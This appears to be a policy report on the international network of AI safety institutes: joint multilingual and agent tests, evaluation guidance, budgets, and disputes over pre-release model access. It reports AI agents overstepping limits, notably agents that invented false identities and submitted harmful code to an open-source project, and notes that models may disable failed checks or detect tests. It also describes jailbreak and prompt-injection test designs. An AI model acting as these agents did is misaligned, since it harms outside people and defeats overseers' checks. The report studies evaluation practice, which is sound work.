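Members used the pilot to study the process of testing together. They knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. As a result, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* contains almost nothing on whether Llama was safe. Its main result beyond the scoring gaps was that the model did better in English than in any other language, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili.

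In February 2025 members tested whether safeguards that work in English also hold in other languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits Singapore, Japan and the UK with leading the exercise, which also had a cybersecurity strand. The language tests used 699 English prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or for private information, some were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and some were harmless. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations, which native speakers checked. Singapore then ran the prompts and had a third model grade the answers. Human graders also marked the answers, and their grades were used where the two disagreed.

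*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, the models unexpectedly did worse in English than in the other languages. In the best of those, the rate of acceptable answers was about 8% higher than in English for one model and 14% higher for the other.

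The most useful finding for other evaluators is that the grading model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The grading model accepted this answer because of the warning, and the human grader rejected it.

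Only a local team would have noticed some of the problems. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models, did a single run in each language, used few human graders and relied on translations of uneven quality. They also don't reveal which model got which score, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to use the results. In Kiswahili, the models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm, but a company choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for a service in Kenya can't tell from the report which one to avoid.

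Members put the prompts on Moonshot, Singapore's open testing toolkit, so that anyone could repeat the tests. It is not known how many people have done so. The institutes used what they learned to change the next exercise. They used two grading models instead of one, and kept the models' verdicts off the main sheet that the human graders filled in, so that the verdicts would not influence the graders.

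### Agents, and then a pause

The July 2025 exercise was the largest. In Singapore's half, two agents received simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger, which the agent had to ignore. Some requests were ambiguous, for example because two contacts had the same name, and a safe agent would ask which one the user meant.

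Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other, far below the rates for conversation in the February exercise. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because the pass rate is the share of all tasks completed safely. An agent that can't use its email tool will score badly even if it leaks nothing. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

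The comparison between languages is also shaky. The two agents together passed about 40% of the tasks in English and about 35% overall. With 312 English results (156 tasks for each agent), the margin of error is between 5 and 6 points, so chance could explain the whole difference. Seah and colleagues accept that the sample is small and put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. For example, agents sometimes noticed that the test was a simulation. One agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly.

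In the cybersecurity half, the agents ran into faults in the test's virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. More capable agents would probably have worked around the faults, so the scores may understate what the models could do on working machines. Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to check that every task can be solved, and to try settings on a few tasks before paying for a full run.

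*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published reports of all three exercises to establish what each institute did. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's role grew from grading Kiswahili answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income doesn't fully explain the division of labour. The reports don't show whether the two countries preferred these roles or had no alternative.

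This matters for the network's promise to include countries at all levels of development. Kenya's researchers contributed useful material and are credited as co-authors, but the exercises do not show that they could now run such a test on their own. The grading models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's team was well placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the software that made them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

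They found no joint exercise published after July 2025, although the network had published three in the nine months before that. The gap has lasted well over a year and began before the network changed its name. Members have since put their shared effort into writing down methods. The choice is defensible, since the exercises had exposed many disagreements about method, but it means the network has not jointly tested any of the much more capable models of 2026. The reports of the three exercises also do not describe testing a model before its release.

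### The documents of 2026

In February 2026 the network published the eight points its members had agreed on in San Diego. Some are close to truisms, for example that an evaluation should have a clear objective and main findings that non-specialists can understand. Others cover things evaluators often leave out, such as estimates of uncertainty. UK AISI calls these estimates "critical for statistical validity", yet Singapore reported its scores without any in the 2024 pilot. Members also agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from the published account, and that evaluators should consider several languages and cultures.

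The network may have endorsed this consensus rather than produced it. NIST said that the agreement reflected much of the US centre's existing work, including draft guidance just released for public comment. The clearest influence is therefore the US centre's on the network, and the agreement is not evidence that the network changed American practice. It still has some value, because nine other governments have now accepted advice they might have ignored in an American document.

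The July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is far more detailed. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and covers the process from choosing a test to finding errors in the results. Some of its advice is specific enough to change how an evaluator works.

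For instance, evaluators who keep adjusting their instructions until a model does well on a set of questions can end up with instructions that suit only those questions. The guidance therefore tells them to divide the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for adjusting the instructions, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score only. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4, 146 and 50.

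This makes the score less biased but also less precise. If the model gets 60% right, the margin of error is about 7 points with all 200 questions and about 14 with 50. The guidance states that the right split depends on how many questions there are, and recommends that evaluators calculate in advance how many they need.

It also warns that models may cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check they have failed. A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. When one model grades another, evaluators should compare a sample of the grades with human grades. The February 2025 exercise illustrates why, but Seah and colleagues say the weakness of grading models is commonly understood, so the network can't claim to have discovered it.

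The guidance has large omissions, including tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These are among the tests that matter most for catastrophic misuse. Members had tested agents together a year earlier, yet they refer evaluators elsewhere for advice on testing them. They also left out how to interpret results, which the 2024 mission statement had named as one of the network's four areas of work.

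Individual institutes wrote papers to accompany the guidance, each on a question left open in San Diego:

- **Singapore:** The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people use applications, not bare models. It recommends realistic test environments, and measures that take in how a system reached a result as well as the result itself.
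- **Canada:** Its institute argues for publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods as fully as possible, while holding back dangerous material such as test questions on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
- **France:** Its institute suggests starting with quick, cheap tests and going deeper only where they find something, according to UK AISI.

Canada's paper, on the ISED site, lists a further contribution from the EU AI Office's safety unit. The papers are sensible, but each has only the authority of the institute that wrote it. The Canadian and French advice also conflicts somewhat, because full reporting takes time that a small evaluator may not have.

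The July guidance has had little visible uptake. Australia's industry department republished it on 24 July as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), but Australia is a member of the network, and republishing the guidance is not the same as adopting it. It is not established whether standards bodies, regulators or outside evaluators have adopted it, or whether developers have used it in their system cards, the documents in which they report their own tests of a model. The guidance cites the EU's code of practice, but the code came out a year earlier, so the citation shows only that the code influenced the network. The guidance has also been out for less than five months, which is a short time for a standards body to take up anything.

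### What members did alone or in pairs

Inspect, the UK's testing software, is the most widely used tool from any of the institutes. It supplies the parts that most evaluations need, such as code for sending questions to a model, isolating an agent from other systems and recording what happens. The UK government announced its release in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, before the network existed.

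Inspect has evidence of adoption that the network's documents lack. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tried it for three months before switching from its own software. Apollo explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that Inspect already did what it needed and would probably gain features that would take Apollo months to build. The UK's AI Security Institute has counted more than 240 contributors to the main software and reports that other government institutions use it too. In June 2026, the institute released more of its tools in an Engineering Playbook.

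The network deserves a little of the credit. Its pilot ran tests on both Inspect and Moonshot to see how well they worked together, and the July guidance recommends both by name. But the software saved Apollo work, which gave it a practical reason to switch regardless of the network. Following the guidance doesn't save evaluators work right away.

Institutes have also tested unreleased models outside the network's joint exercises. The UK and US institutes, working as a pair rather than through the network, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared early results in the week the network launched. According to TIME, they found that testers could "routinely" get round the model's safeguards.

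The same goes for the faults the UK institute has found on its own. Besides the loopholes in GPT-5 and dozens of other vulnerabilities, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. They also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain harmful requests, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. So developers can make safeguards much stronger, though none has yet held completely.

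It is hard to judge how much of that strength is due to the institute. The UK government claims in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies make decisions about deployment. But the government is describing its own institute, and developers also have testers and commercial reasons to fix faults. The GPT-5 case is better evidence than this general claim because it involves specific faults that OpenAI fixed before a particular release.

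Members have also continued to make bilateral agreements. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024, six months before the network's launch. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, share more information and hold regular exchanges on frontier models and evaluation methods. They commit only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The UK also issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026 with Germany, which has no institute of its own in the network.

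The announcement with Canada doesn't mention the network. The two governments will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Four of those five countries are in the network, so the most sensitive information may pass among fewer than half of its members. Intelligence allies already have secure systems and long experience of keeping one another's secrets, so the choice is understandable. But it suggests that even two active members see the network as a place to discuss methods rather than share warnings.

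The clearest documented case of a network result leading to new research is a test that Singapore's institute ran with one partner after the joint agent exercise. That exercise had shown that agents could mishandle private data during routine work, without anyone attacking them. The institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes the follow-up, for which the partners designed more realistic tasks to study the problem.

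### Output, adoption and effect on safety

The network's output has been reasonably good for a body with no staff or budget of its own. Some of it would probably have existed anyway, since the US centre had drafted guidance on automated tests and the UK had Inspect. The network made the most difference through its multilingual work. No single institute had native speakers of Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu who could translate the prompts and judge the answers, and one government would have been slow to hire them all.

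The main users of the network's work have been its own members. They used lessons from one exercise to improve the next, and Singapore followed up on a finding. These uses count for more than another government republishing a document. But the network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators, so its success or failure should show in their methods. If an evaluator adopted the three-way division of questions and cited the guidance as its reason, that would be better evidence of success than endorsements.

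An effect on safety is even harder to show, and no developer has yet been shown to have changed a model because of a joint exercise. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using information up to August 2026. They found most of them weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions, and listed comparable safety evaluations among the tasks that remain. However, the study didn't measure the network's influence, and countries might have been further behind without the network.

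Members could fairly easily check whether the exercise had an effect. They could run the 2025 prompts on newer models from the same developers, name the models this time, and see whether the gap in Kiswahili has closed. They would also need to add new prompts, because the 2025 ones have been public for more than a year and developers may have trained on them. An improvement would not prove that the exercise had caused it, but members could ask the developers what they had changed and why.

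## Budgets and staff compared with AI developers

Rerunning the 2025 prompts would cost little, but joint testing of the strongest 2026 models would take far more staff and computing power. The members would have to supply both, because the network's founding text gives it no budget. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and funding that averages at least £60 million a year. The US centre has about $15 million, and several other members' current budgets are hard to establish.

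### What each member has

The UK's science and technology department set aside £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year (DSIT, 2026). The government announced another £120 million in October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the two averages are about $80 million and $121 million.

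The think tank IFP puts the US centre's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, and in June a House committee advanced a bill to authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

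For most other members, the figures date from the comparison that Araujo and colleagues published in October 2024.

| Member | Funding | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240 million | Four financial years from 2026–27 | DSIT |
| UK | £120 million | Additional money announced in October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| US | About $15 million | The 2026 financial year | IFP |
| EU | €46.5 million | Setup funding, as of 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
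| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, announced in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore | $37 million | Setup funding from 2022, for the centre that became the institute | Araujo and colleagues |
| Japan, France | Unclear in 2024 | | Araujo and colleagues |
| Australia, Kenya, South Korea | Not in the 2024 comparison | | |

These sums can't be ranked exactly, because some are setup money rather than annual budgets, and the EU AI Office enforces a law as well as testing models. South Korea's pledge of $1.8 million a year for research on synthetic content covers one programme, not its whole institute. Even so, the UK institute has more than five times the annual budget of the US centre, although the US has a much larger economy and is home to many of the leading developers. IFP calculates that if the US spent the same share of its government budget on testing as the UK does, its centre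 would get $850 million a year.

Staff numbers are just as uneven. The UK institute had just over 30 technical researchers in mid-2024, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The US centre had around a dozen staff in 2024, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still called it "tiny" in November 2026.

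### An hour of capital spending

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The four plans total as much as $740 billion, more than 9,000 times the UK institute's annual average of $80 million before the October money.

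This comparison overstates the institutes' disadvantage. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years and mostly serve customers or train models. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. An institute tests a model that someone else has already trained, often on the developer's own servers, so it doesn't need its own data centre. The ratio does show that governments could not afford to repeat the developers' training runs to check how a model came to behave as it does.

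### What thorough testing would cost

A fairer benchmark is what the US centre would need to do all the work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP estimated this at up to $84 million a year. Of that, $24.6 million would go to building evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations. Most of the rest would pay for other expert staff, work with industry and foreign partners, management and overheads.

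If such a centre tested 30 models a year (an invented figure), its $38.3 million would come to about $1.3 million per model for building and running the tests. That somewhat overstates the cost of testing, since the money also pays for writing standards and studying foreign competitors. At that rate, Canada's budget of roughly US$7 million a year would cover five models if its institute did nothing else.

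By this measure, the US centre has 18% of what it needs, a shortfall of $69 million. The gap is serious, but the US government could close it for about the price of one F-35 fighter. The UK institute, at $80 million, almost reaches the target. But IFP used the UK's staffing to check its own estimates, so the match isn't independent evidence that the UK has enough. IFP is also arguing for a bigger budget, and some of its $84 million is for duties that other institutes don't have.

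IFP also estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration requested. This version could run basic tests for the main dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would have little capacity to work with international partners. So even if Congress granted the full request, the US might have few people to spare for the network.

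### How a shortage affects testing

Staff are the largest cost. The Star reported that staff at the UK institute, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A $2 million package would pay ten of them at the top rate. IFP's estimate for the US assumes a similar salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per person with overheads. At that rate, the US centre's $15 million budget would pay for 43 people if it spent nothing on computing power.

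Working for a testing institute can also mean giving up shares in AI developers. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic. After he joined the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

Despite low pay, the UK institute has more than tripled its technical team in about two years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. But some recruits described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay. A newer institute without the UK's reputation would have less to offer recruits. Kore and Dhawan mention joint university appointments, sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships as ways to attract people without matching company pay.

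Computing power is a smaller part of the cost, but it could grow quickly as the tasks get longer. UK AISI has tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled person 20 hours. Suppose an institute gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses its full budget of 2.5 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the test costs $12,500. With 50 million tokens per attempt, the larger budget that UK AISI tried, it costs $250,000.

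IFP sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million. That would pay for about 23 of the larger tests, at $250,000 each. Testing 30 models for three dangers each would take 90 such tests and cost $22.5 million, so IFP's allowance looks low for the most demanding work.

Companies could make up the difference by letting institutes use their models for free. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits worth up to £200 million to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, alongside £100 million of public money. An institute that accepted similar credits would save a lot of money, but it would then depend on the companies it tests for computing as well as access.

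The time institutes have for testing is harder to measure. The UK institute's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. Its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, though testers may well have had access earlier. Neither figure shows how long developers normally allow for a test. Finding the limit of a model's abilities takes longer than showing that one set of safeguards can fail, because evaluators have to try different set-ups and read hundreds of pages of output. More computers can shorten the runs, but they don't shorten the reading much unless evaluators trust another model to do it.

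There may also be more models than testers can handle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eight developers each release four versions a year, and that testing one version for one danger takes five people three weeks. Testing all 32 versions for three dangers would take 1,440 person-weeks, or 33 people working 44 weeks a year. The UK institute could do that with a third of its technical staff, but it would take most of the 43 people the US centre could afford, and an institute with 20 staff could not do it.

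The actual pace has been slower, at a little over one model a month. DSIT counted more than 30 models tested since the UK institute opened in late 2023. An institute that can't test everything has to skip minor updates, test for fewer dangers or put less effort into each model, and it could miss a fault as a result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the UK institute against overstretching its technical staff, and say it should not take on work such as funding research or leading the public sector's use of AI.

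### Checking the developers' work

Some of this shortage matters less if institutes only need to check what developers report. Developers already run many tests, and IFP thinks the US centre does not need many staff to measure general capabilities because industry does this so well.

Suppose a developer reports 100 test results and ten of them are wrong. An institute that reruns 20 of the tests, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the errors. Rerunning only a fifth of the tests therefore gives the developer a strong reason to report accurately. Tax authorities encourage accurate reporting in a similar way when they audit a sample of returns.

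But spot checks can't reveal a danger that the developer never tested for. To find faults, the UK institute's testers design their own attacks, including software that sends a model thousands of automated prompts. An institute therefore needs enough skilled people to attack a model independently, at least for the worst dangers, though a small team that checks samples would be enough for ordinary performance claims.

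### Sharing the load

A network could also help members with small budgets by letting them use one another's tests. As a rough estimate from IFP's figures, an institute that built and ran all its tests alone would spend $38.3 million a year, with $24.6 million going to building them and $13.7 million to running them. If ten institutes split the building cost equally, each would pay $2.5 million for building and the same $13.7 million for running the tests. The total of $16.2 million is 58% less, but still more than twice the annual budget of Canada's institute.

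Members would have to divide up the models as well. If each institute tested a tenth of them, its bill would fall to about $3.8 million, which most governments could afford. But the institutes would have to recognize each other's results, and developers would have to let a single institute test on behalf of all ten. Members would also lose some protection against mistakes, because a flaw in a shared test would affect every result.

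The savings may not last as long as IFP expects, either. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but two of the tests in the network's 2024 pilot were probably already too easy for leading models.

Sharing works best for software, because other institutes can use Inspect and Moonshot without paying to develop them. Confidential results and access to unreleased models are much harder to share, so a small institute can have the tools for a test but no access to the model it wants to test.

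The UK and Singapore are best placed to contribute tests, because both build their own tools and have run models in the network's joint exercises. The US centre has expertise and access, but ABC News reported that it has stopped publishing its research, so other members can learn less from it. Australia, the EU AI Office, France, Japan and South Korea have run tests or variations on them in joint exercises, though Singapore or the UK mostly led the design.

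Canada and Kenya have depended on other members to run the models, and the network depends heavily on the UK. Outside contributors could maintain Inspect if the British government cut its institute's budget, but no other member has shown that it could quickly replace 100 technical staff.

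## Access to models without legal power

The UK institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer provides it, and no British law requires developers to do so. The EU AI Office can legally demand access, but it has no power to approve models before release. In September 2026 it emerged that the UK institute's access also depended on the US government, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

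### What developers agree to share

Developers can voluntarily give government testers access that ordinary customers don't get. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, versions it did not offer to the public, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. This access helps testers find out why an attack worked, so the developer can fix the cause.

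NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements after evaluations that the US centre carried out with the UK institute.

A published example of the terms comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. Under an unpaid agreement, METR had access to the model and its written reasoning for ten business days. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

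A developer can refuse any part of such an arrangement. It can withhold the model, supply only the version with full safeguards, allow three days instead of ten, or ask testers not to publish. Some have refused outright. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the UK institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. Naming the companies responsible was about the only sanction available, and Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to do so.

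UK ministers have presented access to models as something the institute earns. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records one telling Parliament that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the UK's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said that only the US had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. If so, most of the network's members must work with models that are already public. The network's pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download.

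### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office does this work. The Act gives it four main powers:

- It can require a developer to hand over technical documents and other information.
- It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies or if it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
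- It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU for a refusal that would carry no fine in the UK. The EU's powers also cover companies that decline to cooperate voluntarily, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

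The powers are less useful before a model is released. Developers have to notify the Commission when a model passes a computing threshold, which can happen during training, but they don't need its permission to launch. The office also needs a reason to open an evaluation, so it doesn't automatically receive every new model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

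Mythos 5.1 would be an awkward case because Anthropic first offered it only to American organisations and could argue that it had not put the model on the European market. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is available for general use, as the same model with stricter safeguards. If Fable 5.1 is on sale in the EU, the office would have a good argument that it can examine the underlying model.

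It is not clear whether the AI Office has used its power to demand access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1 at that point, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA can't use the AI Office's powers, so its experience isn't evidence that they fail. It does show that an EU body got access to a sensitive American model through negotiation a month after those powers took effect.

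### American controls before September

By then the US government had spent the summer taking a larger part in deciding who could use new models. On 2 June an executive order called on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Officials had reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order also envisaged the US government previewing models before any other "trusted partner", with a classified threshold determining which models were covered.

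Ten days after the order, the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because complying would otherwise have been difficult. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. One of the offices was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which would later ask for models to be kept from the UK. In July, two anonymous sources told CNBC that the government now decided which organisations could use new models from both companies.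 The White House said participation was voluntary, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

The US government did not publish the rules for its reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller AI companies and a proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, to put oversight under civilian control. The secrecy is also a problem for allies, who can't easily tell whether American officials have followed the rules or how long a review should last.

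### The September dispute and the October reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. The announcement did not explain why British testers, who had been allowed to test the equally restricted Mythos 5, were not given access to Mythos 5.1.

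OpenAI acted differently that week. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the UK institute had tested it.

The Financial Times reported the exclusion about a week after the release and said UK officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. The government's public response was mild. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes a Cabinet Office statement that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The Cabinet Office also pointed to the testing of Astra.

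On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) attributes the report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

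The two companies had released three more models two days before Politico's report. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering those models, but neither company confirmed that it did.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Did the UK institute test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No | The institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
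| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports based on anonymous sources |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports based on anonymous sources |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper said that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Reuters relayed the Telegraph's report but got no immediate response from the companies or Trump's representatives, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s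 testing of AI models* (2026). It is not established whether the institute has since tested a new American model before release.

It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that in September the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models, which led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The dates don't fit, because the institute would have needed the model in August to test it before 1 September. Either the White House gave the order earlier than Butcher says, or Anthropic had another reason. It may have been following the June order, which already put the US first.

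Another possible reason is an incident the UK institute had reported in August. In 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, its researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by agents using Mythos 5. In one run, an agent offered harmful code to a real open-source project and invented false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to Ticong, Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour and failures in security controls had both contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. METR could have kept its access during such a pause because it was testing research ability, not hacking. But Anthropic has not said that the pause explains the exclusion.

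### A second government's consent

The dispute showed that a developer's goodwill does not guarantee access. The UK institute had a long working relationship with Anthropic and still lost access to a major model. The September request does not appear to have been legally binding, but the government had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers only three months earlier, which gave both companies a strong reason to comply.

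Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought this was "just the start of what is to come". He called any UK strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years "unserious", according to The Next Web. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The October reversal counts somewhat against McBride's prediction, although it only returned the institute to its earlier position, in which American companies are allowed but not required to share their models with the UK.

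Both governments belong to the network, which had no procedure for handling a dispute between them. Its mission statement doesn't require a member that restricts another's access to give advance warning, explain its reasons, or set a date for reviewing the restriction. The UK, as Network Coordinator, could hardly have mediated its own dispute. It is unclear whether the members discussed the matter or the network made a statement. The Telegraph credits a British minister's lobbying.

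A procedure among the institutes might not have achieved much, because the request came from a White House office and the US centre could not have overruled it. The centre could at least have passed on a complaint and obtained an explanation. But an agreement could prevent such a dispute only if it bound the people who control access, who in this case worked at the White House.

### Testing after release

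Institutes could avoid needing permission by testing models after their public release. Any member can open an account and test Fable 5.1, whatever the US government thinks of the UK institute. Some risks also appear only when companies and government agencies start using a system, as an interviewee says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Testing public models would suit the network well because its smaller members would have almost the same access as the UK.

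Testing through ordinary accounts would not replace what the UK lost in September. The public can't use Mythos 5.1, and testers with an ordinary account can't switch off a model's safeguards, which the UK institute did in its 122 runs. They would learn how well the safeguards work but much less about what the model could do without them. A developer might also block an account that sent thousands of attack prompts.

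Testing is also more useful before a model's launch, because the developer can fix a fault before anyone is exposed to it. By the time testers find a fault in a released model, criminals may have found it too. If people can download the model, a later fix won't reach the copies they already have.

### A legal duty on developers

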